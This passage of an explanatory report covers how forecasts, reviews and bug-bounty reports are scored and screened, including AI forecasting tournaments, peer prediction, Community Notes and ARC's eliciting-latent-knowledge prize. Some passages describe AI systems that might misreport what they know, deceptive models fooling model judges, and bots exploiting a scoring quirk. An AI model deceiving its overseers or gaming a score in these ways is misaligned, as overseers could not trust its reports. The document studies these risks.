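Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This supports giving the experts' 3% more weight too, but only a little. If AI improves faster than people expect, all four questions about AI progress will probably come out the same way, so they are closer to one test than to four. The experts may also have had high estimates of both progress and danger because people who expect both are more likely to work on AI risk.

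The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but individuals were less accurate than two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

### Somebody has to decide what happened

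All of these scores depend on *resolution*, the step in which someone decides how each question came out or looks it up in an agreed source. Resolution is easy to overlook because it takes seconds when the question is clearly worded. If the wording is unclear, the organiser has to make a judgement much like a bug bounty reviewer's, often with more money at stake.

In 2025, a widely reported dispute arose over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, had asked whether he would wear one before July, and people traded more than $200 million on the question. In late June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called it a suit and other people disagreed. More evidence would not have settled the dispute, because the photographs were public. The rules relied on a consensus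 of credible reporting, and there was none. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token, who decided on "No".

"Artificial general intelligence" is a much vaguer term than "suit". One question in the 2022 tournament avoids defining it by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The wording makes a dispute less likely, but forecasters have to predict what one person will say as well as what AI will be able to do.

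An ambiguous question can also change the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. A human superforecaster answered 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. An AI forecaster warned that there might be no way to tell, because the US doesn't routinely count colds.

Even careful organisers have to annul some questions. In its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions. It annulled only one of the 100 questions that it had also given to professional forecasters, but 13% of the rest, possibly because the professionals had three days and a comment section in which to notice a problem, while each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes.

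Annulling a question is fairer than guessing at the outcome, but it discards every forecast on it. It may also remove some of the most interesting questions, since new kinds of events are the hardest to define in advance.

### AI forecasters in 2026

On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros). A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figures.

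| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores are logarithmic. If the Pros had given 50% to what actually happened, a score of −20 means the bots would typically have given it 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they would have given it 49.9%. As individuals, people still have a slight edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

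ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar result. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported an earlier arrival, in July, when several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

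Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is a serious objection, because teamwork and updating were a large part of what made superforecasters so accurate. The institute itself says its comparison with the old scores becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with people for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also says Metaculus's Pros have led "by a large margin" in every contest, but the 2026 results don't support this.

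Its other criticism is that entrants can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether anyone improved on those prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, if 500 forecasters were all exactly as good as the price, about 11 would finish at least two standard errors ahead of it by luck. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so these results aren't evidence that people forecast better than models.

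Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so copying can't fully explain the Metaculus results, though the bots could still look for related markets elsewhere. Copying matters more for safety work, because a question such as whether a particular laboratory will have a serious accident next year probably has no market to copy. A forecaster that relies on market prices may do much worse on such questions.

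Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top AI forecasters, like top human ones, underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI had solved one by the end of November. A single event is weak evidence, but this error is in the same direction as those of 2022.

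### What cheap entries do to a tournament

The AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Large numbers of cheap reports overwhelm a bug bounty because people have to read them, but a tournament organiser can score thousands of bad forecasts for almost nothing.

Cheap bot forecasts also help with the sample-size problem. The Good Judgment Project paid people who answered at least 25 questions a year, and at that rate one person would take 15 years to answer 384. A bot could answer that many for about $3,000. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave its bots a new question every two hours, and 297 questions counted towards their scores.

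The harm comes when organisers combine the forecasts or pick a winner. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in the summer, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Hundreds of mediocre bots pull the median away from the good ones, and many probably make the same mistakes because they use similar models. An open crowd of bots therefore needs a filter, and Metaculus picks its team by performance on a separate set of questions, much as bug bounty organisers use reputation to decide whose reports deserve attention.

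More entries also mean more lucky ones. If 274 bots were equally skilled, the luckiest would typically finish almost three standard errors above the average. Had it been the only entrant, that score would look like convincing evidence of skill. Separate qualifying questions are therefore important, because a bot that was lucky on the first set is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the second.

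A prize for the top entry creates a worse problem if one person can enter many bots. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. With 1,024 bots, a person could enter every combination at full confidence, and one bot would get a perfect score even if the person knew nothing about the questions. Limits on entries prevent this if organisers can tell who is behind each account.

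Bots can exploit details of the scoring that people can't. One Metaculus question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The site treated the answer as a continuous quantity, and people entered their forecasts by shaping a smooth curve. Some bot makers realised that the answer had to be a whole number and had their bots put all of their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores, although they knew no more about Airbus than before. The scoring rule was still mathematically proper, but bots could express their forecasts more precisely than people could. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a type where the trick doesn't work.

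### From next year to 2100

Ideally, organisers would find the people or bots with the best records on short-term questions and trust their views on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with its 2022 participants and found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

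This is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the earlier formula, 38 questions can separate two forecasters reliably only if one is off by more than 30 points on every question. The participants were also close in skill, with the most and least accurate groups differing by 0.18 standard deviations. A ranking determined largely by luck is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything, even if real skill does.

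Forecasters usually do well on short-term questions by expecting little change. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring bot tournament resolved "No", and the standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots say that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Someone with this habit can build an excellent record over hundreds of questions. But the same habit could produce a badly wrong answer about whether AI will transform or destroy society, because that question is about whether the status quo will end. The record doesn't show whether a forecaster knows when to drop the habit.

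Forecasters also get almost no feedback on long-range questions. An overconfident weather forecaster finds out within days and can adjust, but someone forecasting events in 2100 will probably never find out.

The probabilities in dispute are also small. If the true risk of extinction from AI is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% would need about 680 independent questions of the same kind to get two standard errors ahead of one who says 0.38%, and there is only one such question.

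A forecasting record is still useful for ruling people out. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, and somebody who cannot handle probabilities over six months is unlikely to do better over 60 years. A record is much less useful for settling a disagreement like the one about AI, where both groups have good records or deep knowledge. Reciprocal scoring, a form of peer prediction, doesn't settle it either, because it measures agreement.

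A further problem is that policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they acted, and nobody can score a forecast about a policy that a government didn't choose. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which lets them check forecasts about choices that weren't made the first time. Nobody knows yet whether skill at this carries over to real governments.

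The 2022 questions that resolve in 2030 will let the institute compare forecasters' accuracy over about eight years with their views on long-term risk. Eight years is still a small fraction of the time to 2100, and the answers to many of the AI questions may again depend on the same factor, how fast AI has progressed.

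## Scoring work when no answer will be known

An organiser cannot pay a forecaster in 2027 according to what happens in 2100. The same problem arises with reviewers who judge whether a research proposal is promising, or how much a valid bug report matters, because no later event will show whether they were right. The organiser can score them only against other people's opinions.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other seems natural, but it gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

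### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to pay reviewers that avoids this. Their numerical example is about products, but it works equally well for research proposals. Suppose half of the proposals are strong, and a reviewer gets a good impression of 85% of the strong ones and 45% of the weak ones, so 65% of all impressions are good.

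Two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, read the same proposal. There is a 71% chance that Omar likes it if Ruth does, and a 54% chance if she doesn't. Omar is more likely than not to like it in both cases, so if Ruth were paid for matching his answer, she would say she liked it even when she didn't.

Under peer prediction, the organiser instead turns Ruth's report into a forecast of Omar's. If she reports a bad impression, the organiser forecasts a 54% chance that Omar will report a good one, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If her impression is bad, then under a logarithmic rule she expects a score of −0.69 for reporting it honestly and −0.75 for falsely reporting a good one. Honesty gives her the better expected score even though she expects Omar to disagree with her. She doesn't have to do the calculation herself, but she must trust the organiser's probabilities and Omar's honesty.

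Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. But there are others, in which the reports contain no information about the proposals:

| What both reviewers do | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Report honestly | −0.63 |
| Always say "good" | −0.34 |
| Always say "bad" | −0.77 |

If Omar always says "good", Ruth's best reply is to say it too. Both then score better than honest reviewers, without reading anything.

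Miller and colleagues recognise that reviewers might collude. One of their remedies is to fund each reviewer's payment from another's. This fixes the total, so reviewers can't all earn more by colluding, though they can still all skip the reading. An organiser can also wait until the reports are in before choosing which reviewers to compare, and bring in an outside expert if the pattern looks suspicious.

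Peer prediction can also be an expensive way to motivate effort. If Omar is honest and Ruth says "good" without reading the proposal, she averages −0.66, only 0.024 points below an honest reviewer. If reading it properly takes $100 worth of her time, a point has to be worth more than $4,100 for the effort to be worthwhile. A reviewer who reported a good impression would then earn about $3,700 more if one colleague agreed than if that colleague didn't. Averaging the score over several colleagues, as Miller and colleagues suggest for reviewers who dislike risk, would make the payments vary less.

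The method also has trouble with reviewers who know each other's tastes. If Ruth knows that Omar favours any work with a theorem in it, she can predict his report better than the organiser can, and may adjust her own report to match. Miller and colleagues note that no scoring formula can then recover only her own opinion. Reviewers also form graded impressions but have to report them as "yes" or "no". *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) shows that, under several well-known schemes, only certain cut-offs between the two answers are equilibria, and some of those are unstable. A panel's standard for "important" could therefore drift for reasons unrelated to how important the work is.

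In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested how people behave under these incentives. They recruited more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In each round, each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which kind it was. In most versions, the clown paid players according to how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, everyone earned $1.20 or $1.50 if they all made the same claim regardless of their sweets, and an average of $0.91 if they were all honest.

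When giving the same answer paid more, most players learned to do so. Other payment rules removed the simplest ways of coordinating or made them less profitable, which discouraged coordination but didn't make players honest. Most people who played without peer prediction told the truth throughout. The game made coordination fairly easy, because the same few players met for 20 or 30 rounds and could see earlier claims. The instructions also said that misreporting was fine. Even so, the result should worry an organiser whose reviewers are already honest, because the payments could make them less so.

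Peer prediction may work better on machines. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores language models by how well their answers help predict one another, without an answer key. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times. But models trained on similar data can share mistakes, as the judges of harmful text did in the Munich and Montreal audit, and shared mistakes also make answers predictable.

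### Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different scheme in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Respondents answer a question and predict how many others will give each answer. They earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a survey asks employees of AI companies whether they have seen a colleague skip a required safety test, and asks them to predict what percentage of respondents will give each answer. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, each "yes" earns an *information score* of log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The other 60% say no, and if the average prediction for "no" was 75%, each "no" earns log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. (The logarithms are natural, and the averages are geometric means.) A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that people take them seriously.

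Honesty is the better strategy because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. An employee who has seen a skipped test will give a higher estimate of how common such lapses are than an employee who hasn't. The first employee therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, so "yes" is their better answer. An honest minority can score well under this method, but would lose out if people were paid for agreeing with each other.

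Some evidence suggests that this works. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey of psychologists in which more people admitted to questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group. Few people would falsely confess to bad research, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

The original method guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an infinite number of respondents, although later versions work with small groups. It is also vulnerable to fake accounts, which matters when anyone can join. Suppose 100 honest reviewers assess a bug, five call it critical, and all 100 predict that 5% will. If one person adds 20 accounts that call it critical and also predict 5%, the share calling it critical rises to 21%. Each fake account then gets an information score of 1.43, while each of the 95 honest reviewers who didn't call it critical gets −0.18.

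Few respondents could check that honesty maximises such a score. Economists have invented more than two dozen schemes for rewarding honesty without verification, but there is little evidence that they make people more honest, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) propose a simpler scheme for yes-or-no questions. Participants decide whether to pay for information, then bet on whether the share of "yes" answers will be higher or lower than people expected beforehand. In their two experiments, the bets encouraged participants to acquire information and reveal it.

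### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal scoring* is the version of peer prediction that forecasting researchers have developed most. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if every group expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

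In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which had answers within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In two groups, the five people with the best scores won $100 each, while the third, unscored group had a random draw. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower numbers are better.

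| Basis for the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across the whole forecast range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The two scored groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, the central estimate. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). Both clearly did better than the unscored group.

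But the 17 superforecasters in the comparison group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match experts who are themselves trying to predict those outcomes. For a question about 2100, neither group's rewards could depend on the real outcome, because it would not be known in time.

A second study came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors show that two good teams reading the same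 news and epidemiological models can agree and both be far off, though they don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards predicting the consensus. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance, but expects the other group to say 1%, does best by reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from others with strong records. This is reasonable for ordinary questions, but the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were far apart on extinction from AI, so a superforecaster scored against the experts would have had to abandon their own view to score well. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was 15%.

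The scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. If one forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language, using it will move their forecast away from the other group's. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This works for information that is merely hard to find. But if each person's chance is 0.1%, as it might be for a fact known only inside an AI company, the chance that they all miss it is 95%, and the forecaster has an incentive to leave it out.

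Groups can also settle on a lazy answer, such as the first number a search engine shows. Karger and colleagues use a simple model to show that this stops being an equilibrium if everybody knows that at least one participant will work hard. In practice, they would rely on forecasters who value their reputations and on judges who grade the written reasoning.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would extend the approach from forecasts to judgements of which questions are worth asking, which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce a risk most. This would cover judgements of importance, which automatic checks handle worst, but fashions in a field probably influence these judgements even more than they influence forecasts.

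### Spot checks

An organiser can often get a trustworthy verdict on any one submission but can't afford one for all of them. The organiser can then have an expert check a random sample, pay the reviewers of those submissions for agreeing with the expert, and pay the other reviewers a flat amount.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares spot checks alone with schemes that use spot checks for part of the work and peer prediction for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the combination needs at least as many expert checks, even though it also uses what the reviewers reveal about each other. Their proof covers every peer prediction scheme they knew of that works without detailed knowledge of how reviewers form their opinions.

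The proof depends on reviewers being able to see superficial features of the work with little effort. Students grading each other's essays, for example, can see length and spelling at a glance. If they all grade on these features, their grades will agree closely, and peer prediction will reward them for it. An organiser who uses peer prediction therefore has to check enough work to make honest grading better for a reviewer than following the group. With a flat payment, a reviewer's pay doesn't depend on what the others do, so the checks only have to make honest work better than guessing for that reviewer.

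How often the expert needs to check depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose a careful review takes $10 worth of effort and agrees with the expert 90% of the time, while a glance takes no effort and agrees 60% of the time. If the bonus for agreement is *B* and the chance of a check is *p*, a reviewer does better by being careful when *p* × *B* × 0.3 is more than $10. With a $200 bonus, the expert has to check one review in six. With a $1,000 bonus, one in 30 is enough. The average bonus paid for a careful review is about $30 in both cases.

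The theorem has conditions that matter for safety work. It assumes that rewards are free to the organiser, as grades and points are, and minimises only the number of checks, so it doesn't show which scheme is cheaper when the rewards are cash. The expert's verdicts can be noisy, but they have to be unbiased. If a company's own staff make the checks and tend to play down flaws in its products, reviewers will learn to play them down too. The expert also has to be able to reach a verdict, which rules out spot checks for the probability of extinction.

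The method is practical where the conditions hold. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary of the same research, reports that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years of a large university class. A bounty with thousands of reports and a few trusted experts is similar, and its reviewers might reward superficial features such as length and neat formatting.

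### Agreement across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also relies on agreement, but gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the core model in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as:

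predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The computer estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the original design, X showed a note publicly if *i*ₙ reached 0.40.

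Suppose μ is 0.2, the raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A note that everyone finds helpful gets an *i*ₙ of 0.8. Suppose instead that 90 raters on one side find a note helpful and 10 on the other side don't. The model fits these ratings with a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note and an *i*ₙ of only 0.3, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. (The real system also shrinks its estimates so that a few ratings don't sway them too much.) Extra votes from one side therefore have little effect, which makes the system harder for a faction to control than a simple majority vote.

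The notes that pass seem to be accurate. *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccination Misinformation* (Allen, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found about 97% of them entirely accurate. But raters can check claims about vaccines against a large scientific literature, so the figure may not hold for questions that nobody can answer yet.

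This process is slow and leaves most notes unpublished. According to a 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, more than 90% of notes never appeared publicly, and those that did took 14 days on average in 2025. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues found that a note reduced reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened.

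In July 2025, X began a pilot in which AI systems write notes while people still do the rating. This could produce notes sooner and for more posts. But if nine notes in ten already fail to win enough agreement, the main shortage is of ratings, and more notes will leave fewer raters for each one. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by researchers from X and several universities, acknowledges this risk and the risk that AI systems will learn to write notes that are persuasive without being accurate.

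A safety program could use the same formula to find explanations of AI risk that both worried experts and sceptical superforecasters consider useful. The formula would need many raters who each rate many items, so a panel of ten would be too small. It would also hide a correct warning if only one side accepted it.

### How far expert reviewers agree

Most research prizes rely on a panel of experts instead of a formula. The best evidence on the consistency of such panels comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of papers, so committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with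 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, went back to its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with later citations, while among rejected papers they did. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. (Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too.)

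If half of the variation in scores is specific to the reviewer, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The average scores of two independent three-person panels would have a correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine expert reviewers on each panel, which is more than most prizes can afford per entry.

### A prize for ideas that survive an attack

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a prize contest in which it reduced what the judges had to decide. The contest was about *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and somebody tampers with the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but training could teach it to report what a person watching the screen would believe.

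ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that its published counterexamples didn't already defeat. ARC's researchers judged each entry by trying to think of a plausible case in which the strategy would still produce a system that misreports what it knows. If they found one, the entry could still win a prize as long as the counterexample was new, because they had learned something from finding it.

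ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the largest prize on offer. In its published results, ARC grouped many of the winning ideas into a few families, such as rewarding reports that are useful to a second AI system, and described counterexamples to them. ARC therefore learned more about which approaches fail, and why, than about how to solve the problem.

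A counterexample is easier to defend than a score of 6 out of 10, because anyone, including the entrant, can examine it and point out any flaws. Failing to find one proves much less, since a cleverer judge might have succeeded. ARC's judges still had to decide whether a counterexample was plausible and whether an idea was worth $5,000 or $20,000, and a second panel might well have decided differently.

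## Screening contributors before reading their work

ARC's judges could read all 197 proposals they received. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, about a quarter of them valid, according to company figures in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*. At that volume, platforms try to turn away bad reports before a person reads them. They do this by checking the sender's record, charging the sender money, or having software read the report first.

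### Reputation thresholds and trial reports

HackerOne gives contributors a score called *signal*, based on how reviewers judged their reports over the past 365 days. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a program can set any minimum score from −1.0 to 7.0. The usual setting, 0.0, excludes contributors with negative scores. Only a minority of active contributors score above 3.0.

People below a program's minimum get three *trial reports* in total to use across all the programs they don't qualify for. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that a single valid report restores all three. Anyone who uses all three without success has to wait 90 days.

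A newcomer whose reports are valid 25% of the time, roughly the platform average, has a 42% chance of failing all three trial reports. Someone who submits guesses that each have a 2% chance of being valid has a 94% chance of failing all three. The rule therefore stops most guessers quickly, but it also stops many ordinary beginners. An account that never succeeds can still send about 12 reports a year.

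Some programs are stricter. Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the project began to require a signal of 1.0 but still let newcomers submit. On 19 February, Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from people with no signal, who now have to find the right member of its security staff on Slack and send them a direct message.

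Screening by track record affects experts as well as newcomers. An expert who finds one serious flaw every two years often has no record from the past 365 days. A score earned by finding website bugs is also weak evidence of whether somebody can judge a model's answers about biology, and a microbiologist who has never reported a bug has no score.

There is little good evidence on how much thresholds help. When HackerOne introduced them in 2016, 28% of reports were spam or not applicable, and 10% of contributors sent half of these, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. If those contributors sent nothing else, excluding them would have cut the share to 16%. Laszka and colleagues credit thresholds and rate limits with reducing HackerOne's invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. But the share had already fallen to 28% before the new thresholds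 took effect, so most of the reduction came from earlier measures.

Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings were not enough to protect curl in 2025. A rejected report lowers the sender's reputation, but he called this "a very small nudge" when it happens once in a single project.

### Limits on reports, and a model of how hackers respond

Bugcrowd, a rival platform, said in March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It later limited how many reports a low-performing account can have under review at once. This protects reviewers when they fall behind, but a contributor who finds a serious flaw while at the limit has to wait for a verdict on an earlier report before sending it.

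In an earlier model, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags compare such limits with accuracy thresholds and with deductions for invalid reports. They assume that finding possible flaws and checking them both have diminishing returns, and that a fixed share of the possible flaws are real. Hackers report every possible flaw except those they have checked and found to be false. The organisation pays a bounty for each valid report and bears the cost of processing every report.

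In the first example, all hackers are alike and fairly good at checking. One in five of their discoveries is real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report. The table compares each policy with no policy at the same bounty. The gains come from the paper, and the other two columns follow from its formulas.

| Policy | Organisation's gain | Valid reports lost | Invalid reports removed |
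| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum accuracy of 74% | 70% | 24% | 93% |
| Best limit on the number of reports | 55% | 34% | 99% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 69% | 29% | 100% |

Every policy reduces the number of valid reports because checking makes each discovery more work, so hackers look for fewer flaws. The organisation still benefits overall because it had been processing four invalid reports for every valid one. If missing a flaw did much more harm, losing a quarter of the valid reports could outweigh the savings.

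The accuracy threshold and the deduction work about equally well, and both still work if the organisation sets them somewhat too high or too low. The limit on reports is riskier, because a badly chosen limit can leave the organisation worse off than having no policy. When some hackers are much worse at checking than others, the deduction clearly works best, as in the two-type example earlier in this report. If the bounty is too low, none of the policies helps. *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags, 2017) later presented a framework of two models for comparing such policies.

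The model assumes that reviewers never reject a valid report by mistake, that there are no newcomers with unknown accuracy, and that nobody can escape a bad record by opening another account.

### New accounts and identity checks

That last assumption fails in practice. Bugcrowd found people spreading low-quality reports across several accounts to get around its rules. Some accounts appeared to belong to security firms that were using its reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems. Even a rejection is useful to such a firm, so a low acceptance rate doesn't discourage it.

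Bugcrowd responded by permanently banning accounts that submitted reports in bulk this way. Anyone with ten invalid reports had to verify their identity. Ten invalid reports in a row led to a review and possibly a 30-day suspension, if the reports came from AI or other automated tools and the sender had not checked them properly.

In May 2026, Bugcrowd extended its identity check to everyone who submits to its managed bounties. The check requires a live selfie and a government-issued document, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. HackerOne introduced a similar requirement for its bounties that summer. Without an identity check, a person with 100 accounts could send 300 trial reports before running out.

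Both companies still accept reports to unpaid disclosure programs without an identity check, so people who want to stay anonymous can report a flaw.

In 2022 the security company Sophos paid $20,000 for a flaw report from somebody using a pseudonym, who claimed to be in Japan but whose device appeared to be in China. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says attackers had been using the same flaw before the report arrived, though the company can't prove a connection. That possible connection is a reason to check who is reporting, but an identity check might have deterred this person, and Sophos would then have lost a report of a real flaw.

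### Entry fees and deposits

When people suggested that curl charge for each report, Stenberg gave three reasons for dropping the bounty instead:

- Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated.
- Refunds, disputed payments and complaints create more work.
- A fee would keep out some people with real findings.

He added that curl might have to charge a fee later anyway. The argument for charging is that a bad report would then cost the sender money, instead of only taking up reviewers' time. Cohen's proposed deposit would also partly answer the third objection, since people with valid reports would get their money back, though they would still need to have the money upfront.

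Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had adopted an earlier proposal to charge contributors for processing their submissions, because it would deter too many of them. Two platforms that run bounties and audit contests for blockchain software now require deposits. Contributors can pay more easily there because they can use a digital wallet.

Code4rena's *Bounties* requires a deposit of 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency) for every submission. The contributor gets it back if the report is valid or if the project acknowledges the problem but decides not to fix it. Contributors lose the deposit if the report is invalid, even if they made an honest mistake.

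Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lets each program decide whether to require a deposit and how large it should be, with $100 as an example. Contributors lose the deposit for spam, AI-generated reports, repeated abuse or deliberately exaggerated severity, but not for an ordinary mistake. Neither platform's rules include figures on whether deposits reduced bad reports or drove away good contributors.

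The earlier deposit formula suggests that $25 is too little to deter guesses when rewards are large. Code4rena's bounties normally accept only high and critical flaws. If such a flaw earns $5,000 and a report costs $5 to prepare, a $25 deposit raises the break-even chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. A guess with a 1% chance would still earn about $20 on average. Raising the break-even chance to 10% would take a $550 deposit. The $25 deposit is more useful against reports with almost no chance of success, since sending 1,000 of them would cost $25,000 in deposits.

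Cantina's rule is easier on honest contributors but does little to discourage plausible guesses, because people who send them expect a refund. Someone also has to read a report to decide whether it was an honest mistake or spam, so the deposit saves reviewers time only if it stops people from sending the report.

Cohen acknowledges that disputes over which mistakes were honest might force a program to charge a discretionary fee instead. Deposits could also attract scammers, who could set up a bounty for a fake project full of security holes, keep the deposits and pay no rewards. A reader of Cohen's post suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity, so that a company gains nothing by rejecting a report. Code4rena lets contributors appeal a company's verdict, and its staff can appoint judges whose decision is binding.

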